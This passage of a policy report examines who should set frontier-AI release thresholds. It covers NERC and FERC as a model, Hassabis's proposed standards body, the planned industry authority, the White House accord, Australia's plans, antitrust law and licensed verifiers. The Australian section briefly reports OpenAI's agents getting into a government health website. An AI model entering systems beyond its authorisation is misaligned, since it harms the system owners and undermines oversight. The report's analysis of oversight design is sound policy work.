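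A standard that passes goes to NERC's trustees, who must be independent of the companies NERC regulates, and then to FERC. Unlike the SEC, FERC can't rewrite the standard and must either approve it or send it back with reasons. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem. The law tells FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but not to defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. The same division would suit AI thresholds, because a developer's engineers may know best how a test works and also have the most to gain from using it against rivals.

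When FERC orders a new standard, it can get one quickly. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at an electrical substation in California. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard for protecting such sites, and NERC delivered one in May.

FERC achieved much less when it didn't use its powers. After power stations in the American south-west froze in February 2011, investigators from FERC and NERC recommended better protection against cold. NERC responded with voluntary guidance, and FERC could have ordered a mandatory standard but didn't. Ten years later, power stations in Texas froze again, and more than 200 people died in the storm and the blackouts it caused. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather rules that August.

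Industry voters can also reject a standard that FERC has demanded. NERC's rules allow its trustees to step in when this happens, and in August 2024 they did so for a standard on keeping solar and wind farms connected during grid disturbances. An AI standards body would need a similar rule, since companies could otherwise keep voting down a tighter threshold that the government had ordered.

### Hassabis's proposal

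The idea of a FINRA for AI gained momentum on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The essay proposes an American standards body under federal oversight. The industry would probably provide most of the body's funding, because it would need expensive computing and would have to compete for skilled staff.

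The body would set the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class" and update them regularly. These scores would determine which models it reviewed, regardless of where they were developed or whether they were openly released. Hassabis is less specific about which results should stop a release. The body would develop an assessment protocol, and once this had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before being offered in the United States. The body would presumably set the pass marks too, but Hassabis doesn't explain who would vote on them or whether the government could reject a lax one.

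At first, developers would voluntarily share their models "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could share a model two days before release and still comply. In Kahn's summary, developers would submit models at least 30 days before release, which would be a much stronger rule.

The body would also write its first tests in consultation with the developers. Hassabis wants it to eventually create its own held-out tests, but it wouldn't have them yet in its early years, when it would choose its first thresholds.

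Axios interviewed Hassabis before he published his essay. He envisions a board with an independent majority, according to its article *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, would sit alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The essay itself says only that the board "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. A board of 12 with only two such experts would fit that description.

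The independent majority would be a major safeguard and should be in the written proposal. But seven independent members out of 12 would be one vote short of a two-thirds majority, so they would need a vote from a government or open-source representative to tighten a threshold. Hassabis also doesn't define independence, and many Turing Award winners have worked for AI companies or own shares in them.

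### A draft order and a private plan

The White House considered creating an industry-run standards body for AI. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for the SEC to oversee it. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations, but Congress gave FERC a comparable role over NERC and could choose another agency for AI.

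The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. Even a signed order probably couldn't have given the body powers like FINRA's, which rest on an act of Congress.

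President Trump signed a different order in June. It asks developers to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Access would help the government check a threshold, but giving it is voluntary, and the order doesn't create an industry standards body.

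The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. This weakens the threat of government involvement in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. If the government waits for the companies to agree, they can delay its involvement by continuing to disagree.

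OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

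Some reports made the authority sound further along than it was. The headline of Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026) says the companies are creating it, but the article says it had no legal statute and had not yet launched. Most of the coverage also relies on the same report by The Information, so the similar articles don't independently confirm it. OpenAI's statement is firmer evidence, but it describes work on a future body. The authority is therefore best treated as a plan as of December 2026, although it could launch within weeks if the companies keep to their timetable.

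### What the plan leaves open

The authority would set rules for reporting safety incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define how the developers' voluntary safety promises should work in practice. That last task could be the most useful for setting thresholds, because the companies' current promises are vague, but it would also let the three companies agree on a weak interpretation.

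The table compares Hassabis's written proposal with what journalists have reported about the planned authority. The companies may have settled some of the missing points in private.

| Safeguard | Hassabis's essay | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated majority | Independent experts on the board, but no stated majority | No reported rule |
| Voting quota | None stated | None reported |
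| Published votes and reasons | None stated | None reported |
| Money the industry can't withhold | Mostly industry funding, with no protection described | No reported rule |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary at first, up to 30 days before release | Support for outside testing, but no reported right of access |
| The body's own tests | Planned for later | The companies are still debating whether it should test models |
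| Government approval of rules | Federal oversight, without details | None at launch |
| Power to stop a release | Possible once the tests have proved effective | No published enforcement powers |
| Coverage of every advanced developer | Any model above the benchmarks | Membership undecided |

Of these gaps, access and enforcement should probably come first. A majority of unaffiliated members can't set a sensible pass mark without access to the most capable models, and a developer could ignore the result if nobody can stop a release.

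A strict threshold that covers only three companies would leave their rivals free to release similar models. 李 reports that the authority would decide which models need an evaluation, but that Meta and many open-source developers probably wouldn't be in the first round. Their models could come under its standards later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that open-source developers would then have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

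Any rule on independence would also have to be applied to the candidates for the body's leading posts. Asianet Newsable's list includes Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the venture capitalist David Friedberg as possible chairs. Beth Barnes, the head of the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a government adviser who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, are possible scientific advisers. Christiano's board seat would make him affiliated under most definitions, though he could still give advice without voting. 李 notes that the companies had not yet approached some of the people on the list.

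The plan has critics within the industry. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and joint standards do carry antitrust risks. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. His approach would avoid a jointly set lax threshold, but each developer could still set a lax one for itself.

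### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after news of the planned authority, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control.

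1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and tries to stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor examines the company independently.
4. A committee of the company's board reviews whether it has complied.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would help police one another, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. The accord carries no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results (PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

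Under the accord, each company adopts its own controls, with no shared evaluation threshold. The auditor might therefore confirm that a company followed its rules even if those rules were lax. This may help explain why Meta and Nvidia signed, although their leaders had opposed a common regulator.

Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work before the standards they are to audit against are in place. That might be useful if they could criticise the draft standards and publish their objections, but the accord doesn't require companies to let them.

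The board committees are also due to meet by 31 January. A committee of outside directors could resist a reckless chief executive, but directors have duties to the company and its shareholders. They may worry about a lawsuit or a scandal and still give little weight to harm the company would never have to pay for.

### Who should have the last word?

Supporters of an industry-run body argue that it would be quick and well staffed. Hassabis suggests updating its tests about every three months. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the idea of such a body, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, thought the body would be better than direct government regulation.

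The companies have some reason to doubt the government's own testing centre. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Some members of the companies' working group also think the centre lacks the resources to test advanced models thoroughly. But the government could fix that with more money and better pay, and the companies' complaint about weak public testing doesn't justify letting them choose the thresholds.

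Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a dangerous model (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). Altman has proposed an international forum, under American leadership, that would certify companies and countries and could limit their access to advanced models and markets. Both proposals would give a body outside the industry the power to refuse approval. Hassabis would postpone that power until the tests had been shown to work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews, but called for a precise plan to make them compulsory.

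Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, goes further on thresholds. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it accepts that companies should contribute their expertise but insists that the government have final authority to set and enforce standards. ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Government testers would check compliance until there were enough private assessors for the government to approve.

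ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* adds that standards should never fall below a level already set. This would prevent companies from lobbying for a looser threshold after attention had moved elsewhere. But some thresholds should be loosened, because tests can exaggerate a danger and defences can improve. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a threshold based on a bad test could remain in force until then. Requiring a supermajority vote and published evidence to loosen a threshold would keep most of the protection and still allow corrections.

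A government with the final say can also be lax or erratic. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", and an agency under such a president might approve laxer thresholds than an industry body would propose. A government can also act harshly without clear rules. In June the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Such an intervention may frighten developers, but they can't learn from it which threshold would have prevented it.

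NERC's structure looks like the best starting point if Congress is willing to legislate. Technical experts could draft AI thresholds, an unaffiliated board could adopt them, and a federal agency could send back lax ones or order new ones by a fixed date. The agency would need its own testers and unredacted results. It would also need the power, which FERC lacks, to impose a temporary threshold while the body finishes a new one. Otherwise, the companies could benefit from sending the agency one weak draft after another.

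Until Congress acts, the planned authority could adopt some of this voluntarily. Its founding documents could require an unaffiliated majority on its board, and it could publish its votes and give government testers the same evidence as the board. The companies could also sign contracts that let the authority delay a release. They might still withdraw when a delay became expensive, but they would at least have to do so publicly.

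### Australia's planned regulator

Australia has decided to give a government regulator the job of enforcement. On 10 November 2026 it announced plans to legislate compulsory safety protections for "frontier AI" companies that want to operate there. The announcement accompanied a review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

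- keep their systems secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

The new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The compulsory evaluations would address a weakness of the American plans, which still let developers decide what to share.

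But the government has not published a draft law or a start date. It has not defined a frontier AI company or a serious risk, or said what an independent evaluation must include. Most importantly for thresholds, it has not said who would decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. If each company decided this in its own framework, the regulator could end up enforcing thresholds that the companies wrote.

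Australia would also have less leverage than the United States, because a developer could delay releasing a model there and lose only a small part of its sales. Australia's regulator could still influence thresholds elsewhere by publishing what the evaluators find. If an Australian evaluation showed that a model could carry out an attack that the companies' authority had missed, American officials would have evidence, independent of the companies, for a stricter threshold.

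## How antitrust law treats joint standard-setting

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, so antitrust law already applies to anything they agree through their planned standards body. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared evaluation threshold could be such an agreement, because each company promises not to sell certain models. Victims who sue successfully receive three times their losses, and each company in the conspiracy is liable for the whole amount. If an unlawful delay cost business customers $200 million, they could collect $600 million from any one of the developers.

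### Useful standards and restraints of trade

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal without examining their effects. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains that this rule applies to "naked" agreements, which have no connection to a legitimate joint project. Courts judge most other agreements, including most product standards, under the "rule of reason", which has three steps.

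1. The person suing shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by letting customers compare products.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Three developers that used the same cyberattack test and published their scores would have a good defence, because customers could use the scores to compare the models. If the developers also agreed to release their models on the same day, they would struggle to defend that agreement at the third step, because the test works without a common release date.

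Safety is hard to use as a defence under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the rule does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent courts from weighing safer AI against lost competition. Developers would therefore do better to argue that a threshold helps the market, perhaps because hospitals would buy more AI if they trusted the certificate.

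No court has ruled on an agreement about AI thresholds, so the table gives estimates based on older cases.

| Agreement between AI developers | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Use the same cyberattack test and publish the scores | Usually lawful |
| Release no model that completes half of its attempts, but stay free to use a stricter mark | Uncertain, because it limits sales but may have legitimate benefits |
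| Use no mark stricter than "half of attempts" | Hard to defend, because it ends competition on safety |
| Release new models on the same day | Possibly illegal whatever its effects |
| Refuse to deal with developers that reject the standard | Possibly an illegal boycott |

### Carmakers that agreed to clean less

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing on pollution-control equipment. Under a 1955 agreement they shared their patents on such equipment without charge, so no company could gain an advantage by inventing a better device.

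According to the complaint, they also agreed on when to install the equipment. One device fed gases that had leaked from the cylinders back into the engine to burn. The companies waited until the 1963 model year to install it in cars sold outside California, although they could have done so a year earlier. In 1964 they planned to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved controls made by outside suppliers that summer, the carmakers promised to have their own ready for the 1966 models.

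The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, but the sudden change of timetable in 1964 is hard to explain if exhaust controls were really out of reach until 1967. The companies signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, which the court approved in October 1969. They admitted nothing and paid no fine, but they had to stop restraining one another's work on pollution controls, license the shared patents to anyone for free, and accept limits on joint statements to regulators.

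The European Commission obtained admissions from carmakers in a similar case. Modern diesel cars inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) agreed on tank sizes, the distance a car should travel between refills and its average AdBlue consumption. Each company could therefore be confident that its rivals wouldn't clean exhaust gas much better than the law required.

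In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted taking part. The Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because it had never punished a cartel that restricted only technical development. It also told the companies what they could legally do together, such as standardising the AdBlue filler neck.

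The German carmakers had agreed to limit their efforts. AI developers would be making a similar agreement if they promised not to use a threshold stricter than the shared one. The antitrust case against them would be much weaker if the shared threshold were only a minimum and each developer stayed free to do more.

Antitrust officials have also investigated companies for agreeing to stricter standards. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an inquiry into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet tighter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the inquiry in 2020 without bringing a case. Mayer Brown's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) reports that the current US administration is similarly suspicious of joint environmental projects, and that the EU is more permissive.

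### Two ways to misuse a standards body

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers that many states and cities have made law. One rule covers the device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water runs low. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel won an important customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, with a cutoff that worked after a short delay.

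John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the rule. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped McDonnell & Miller write a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, suggested that a delay could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

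Hydrolevel sued, and in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable, although ASME had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. ASME had given the two men authority to speak in its name, and the Court thought liability would make it supervise its volunteers. ASME eventually paid $4.75 million to settle the case.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a proposed change to the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which most American states and many cities follow. Indian Head made plastic pipes for electrical wiring and wanted the code to allow them in more buildings. An expert panel agreed, but the proposal also needed a majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting, where any member present could vote.

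Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe for electrical wiring, planned with other steel companies to pack the meeting with people who would vote against the proposal. They spent more than $100,000 to sign up 230 people, including employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Organisers told them how to vote by walkie-talkie and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390, and would have passed if five of the recruits had not voted.

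A jury found that Allied Tube had subverted the association's process without breaking any of its rules. The jury put Indian Head's loss at $3.8 million, and the damages were tripled under antitrust law. Companies can normally lobby a government together without breaking antitrust law, even for selfish reasons. The Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to Allied Tube because the association was private and many of its members had a financial interest in the result.

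Both cases suggest safeguards for a standards body. After *Hydrolevel*, ASME began requiring at least five people to review each interpretation of its code, and it began publishing the interpretations. An AI body will also be asked to interpret its standards, for example to decide whether a model that exploits a flaw in the simulation has completed the attack. Unaffiliated members should answer these questions, and a developer should be able to appeal. To prevent a packed meeting, the body could fix the number of seats, as balance rules usually require, or count votes by category.

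### What the 2004 Act protects

The *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act* of 2004 reduced the risk for organisations like ASME. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason. An organisation that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work pays only the victim's actual losses if it loses a case. The jury had put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million, so this limit would have kept damages to that amount instead of $9.9 million.

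The Act covers only organisations with fair procedures. They must:

- notify everyone the standard is known to affect and let them take part
- balance the interests so that no single group dominates
- give people access to essential information about proposed and final standards
- consider all objections and reach substantial agreement on the important points
- allow appeals.

The Act doesn't protect the companies that take part in setting standards. Allied Tube would still have owed triple damages, however fair the association's procedures were. This division would work well for AI because a standards body could write tests without fearing a ruinous verdict, while a developer that rigged them would still risk one.

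The planned authority probably wouldn't qualify if its three founders made the decisions alone. The Act also covers only "voluntary consensus standards", which might not include a threshold that developers had to meet before releasing a model.

### Guidance for AI companies in 2026

The Justice Department and the FTC share enforcement of federal antitrust law. In December 2024 they withdrew guidelines on cooperation between competitors that had been in place for more than 20 years. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should cover, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* lists their questions, including whether companies need guidance on sharing data and on setting conditions for dealing with competitors.

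The comment period closed in May. One research group recommended extra protection for joint research by companies with up to 25 per cent of a market, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, but such a limit might exclude the leading AI developers. The experts consulted in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, were still asking for guidance, and no replacement appears to have been issued by year's end.

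AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for a narrow one, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers.

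Officials are sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who is running the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. His department can issue a "business review letter", which states whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. But a letter can take months and doesn't prevent customers or state governments from suing.

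### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would go further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. It would let companies exchange information about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if reducing the risks was their "exclusive purpose".

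An earlier House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee), would have protected exchanges of information to coordinate such delays. The Senate bill expressly protects the agreements themselves. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill. As of December 2026, the Schiff and Banks proposal is still a bill.

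| Safeguard for agreements to delay or limit AI | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Companies notify the Justice Department beforehand of the risk and the planned restriction | They don't need approval and can start immediately, with no end date |
| Companies must prove good faith and an exclusive purpose | An "insubstantial part" of the action may serve other purposes |
| The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the risks overall | The government must prove this, and would need its own technical evidence |
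| The notice goes to the department's antitrust chief | The department must keep it secret from the public |

A summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing and boycotts among the conduct that would stay illegal, but the bill's clause on them applies only to exchanges of information. A court judging an agreement to delay or limit AI would have to rely on the "exclusive purpose" test. Companies that jointly cut off a rival for rejecting their threshold might argue that they were limiting the use of dangerous AI.

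The bill could also protect a lax threshold. Suppose one developer stops any model that completes even one of ten attempted cyberattacks, while two others stop a model only if it completes at least five. All three then agree to use the threshold of five. On paper they have agreed to limit releases, but the only effect is that the first developer has loosened its threshold.

The attorney general could challenge the agreement because it increased the overall risk, but outside researchers wouldn't see the notice, so they couldn't warn him. The bill also covers limits on testing. This makes sense for a biological test that is itself dangerous, but companies might use it to defend an agreement to make three attempts at the cyberattack test instead of ten.

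### Is an exemption worth the risk?

The best argument for an exemption is that a developer may want to be careful but be unable to unless its rivals are too. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a hypothetical in which several companies would each give the government more than the requested 30 days with a new model if their rivals did the same. An agreement between them could benefit the public and still look like a plan to hold products back. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise warns that courts may see a joint slowdown as a restriction of output or innovation.

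The Just Security article gives some evidence that fear of antitrust law already discourages cooperation. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. The article's writers helped develop the proposal behind the bill, so they are not neutral. The same concerns also haven't stopped Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from planning a standards body without an antitrust exemption.

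Cybersecurity is the usual precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress passed a law protecting such sharing the following year. But companies mainly wanted to exchange technical warnings. An article on Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the timing of releases, which affects how they compete.

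Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts wanted guidance without an exemption, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the companies' request "a ruse". They may be too cynical, since a strict shared threshold could protect the public, but well-meaning companies can still agree on a bad one.

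Congress could protect the exchange of test methods and incident reports without exempting joint thresholds. If it also exempts thresholds, several conditions would make the exemption harder to abuse.

- The threshold is a minimum, and any promise not to be stricter stays illegal.
- Unaffiliated members choose the pass mark.
- The companies publish their notice, apart from dangerous details, and show how the threshold compares with the ones they used before.
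- Government testers receive the evidence before the agreement takes effect.
- The exemption expires after a year unless the agency renews it.
- Small developers can take part and face the same tests.

In the example of the three developers, the published comparison would immediately show that the most careful one had loosened its threshold. That developer would also be free to keep stopping models that completed a single attack.

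### Lax thresholds that antitrust law can't reach

Even without an exemption, antitrust law would not prevent many lax thresholds. Companies usually break no antitrust law when they copy one another's weak rules without an agreement. They can also jointly lobby a government agency for a lax threshold, because the Supreme Court ruling that denied antitrust immunity for joint lobbying concerned only lobbying of a private body.

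Antitrust cases also take years. The Supreme Court decided Hydrolevel's case 11 years after ASME's letter, and the European Commission fined the German carmakers almost seven years after their collusion ended. An AI model may be obsolete within months, and any harm from releasing it may be impossible to undo.

Victims also have to show the right kind of harm. Farmers sued the American carmakers over crop damage they blamed on smog, but a federal appeals court held in 1973 that they couldn't claim antitrust damages, because their losses didn't arise in the market where the companies had allegedly stopped competing. Courts still reason this way. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that a federal court dismissed Michigan's case accusing oil companies of conspiring to delay renewable energy, partly because most of the alleged harms were too indirect. A hospital attacked by criminals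 using an AI model could face the same problem.

Customers who have to wait for a better model may find it easier to sue. In September 2026, four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The claim may fail, since executives can call for a slowdown without agreeing to one. But if the consumers prove an agreement, a judge could rule against the companies without deciding whether the slowdown made anyone safer.

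## Licensing several verifiers instead of one standard-setter

Developers that agree on a shared threshold risk an antitrust case, and a single standards body gives them one place to apply pressure. Alternatively, the government can state the outcome it wants, such as a limit on the risk of a catastrophe, and license several private assessors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs) or verifiers. Each verifier chooses its own tests and pass marks and competes for developers' business. The danger is that developers will hire the most lenient verifier.

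### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Clark worked for OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. They thought governments were too slow and had too few experts to write technical rules for AI. The government would set a target and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed it. A regulator that found a cheaper way to meet the target would win customers, so competition should lead to better tests.

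The proposal's worked example is commercial drones whose AI an attacker might fool. A government can measure crash rates, so if it allows 10 crashes per million flights and one licensed regulator's clients have 50, officials will soon notice.

AI catastrophes are too rare to show quickly which verifiers are lenient. Suppose the target is at most a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's clients run a 5 per cent chance. They would still have a 77 per cent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, compared with 95 per cent for the clients of a verifier that just meets the target. The government therefore can't wait for results and has to judge the verifiers' tests and thresholds in advance, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to do without.

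Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, argues that private experts can update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. It was the source of California's bill on verifiers, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in the US Congress, would apply this design to the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its five other sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the same day and was still with them in September. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

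Verifiers would assess "very large" developers, which over the previous three years have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack.

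This standard resembles this report's definition of a lax threshold, but it permits some careless releases. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, so the model meets the standard. A safeguard that cost $100 million and halved the risk would cut the expected harm by $2.5 billion a year, but the standard wouldn't require it.

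The result also depends on guesses. A verifier that put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent would estimate the expected harm at $25 billion and reject the same model.

The developer sets the first risk thresholds for deciding whether a model is dangerous, and must publish a framework describing them. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but the bill doesn't require the official to include a minimum threshold. The verifier then judges whether the framework is adequate.

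The bill separately requires a yearly audit of whether developers have followed their own frameworks, but only the verifier could reject the threshold itself.

To get a licence, a verifier proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use and explains how it will keep them up to date. The under secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding that:

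- the verifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- the verifier departed from its plan in a way that seriously weakened its work
- a change compromised its independence
- models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to make adequate fixes it had recommended
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
- it had failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

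Developers would have to give their verifier timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. If the developer received the report first, it could press for changes before any official read it, much as OpenAI's lawyers could review METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the bill doesn't forbid the verifier from showing the developer a draft.

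The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is good enough. If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must also report that within seven days. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy.

### What a bad report would do

An unfavorable report from a verifier would not by itself stop a release. A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report, but the section on verification sets no penalty for responding and then ignoring the advice. The under secretary must specify in regulations when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those regulations could fill this gap.

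The secretary of commerce could suspend a model only if it presented an "imminent" catastrophic risk, and the verifier would have to refer such a case within 72 hours. A model that failed the benefit-and-risk standard without posing an imminent danger might stay on sale while the dispute continued.

Verifiers would also have little to fear from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. One reason for this immunity is that few assessors could afford insurance against a billion-dollar disaster. But it leaves losing their licence as almost the only penalty for honest but careless work.

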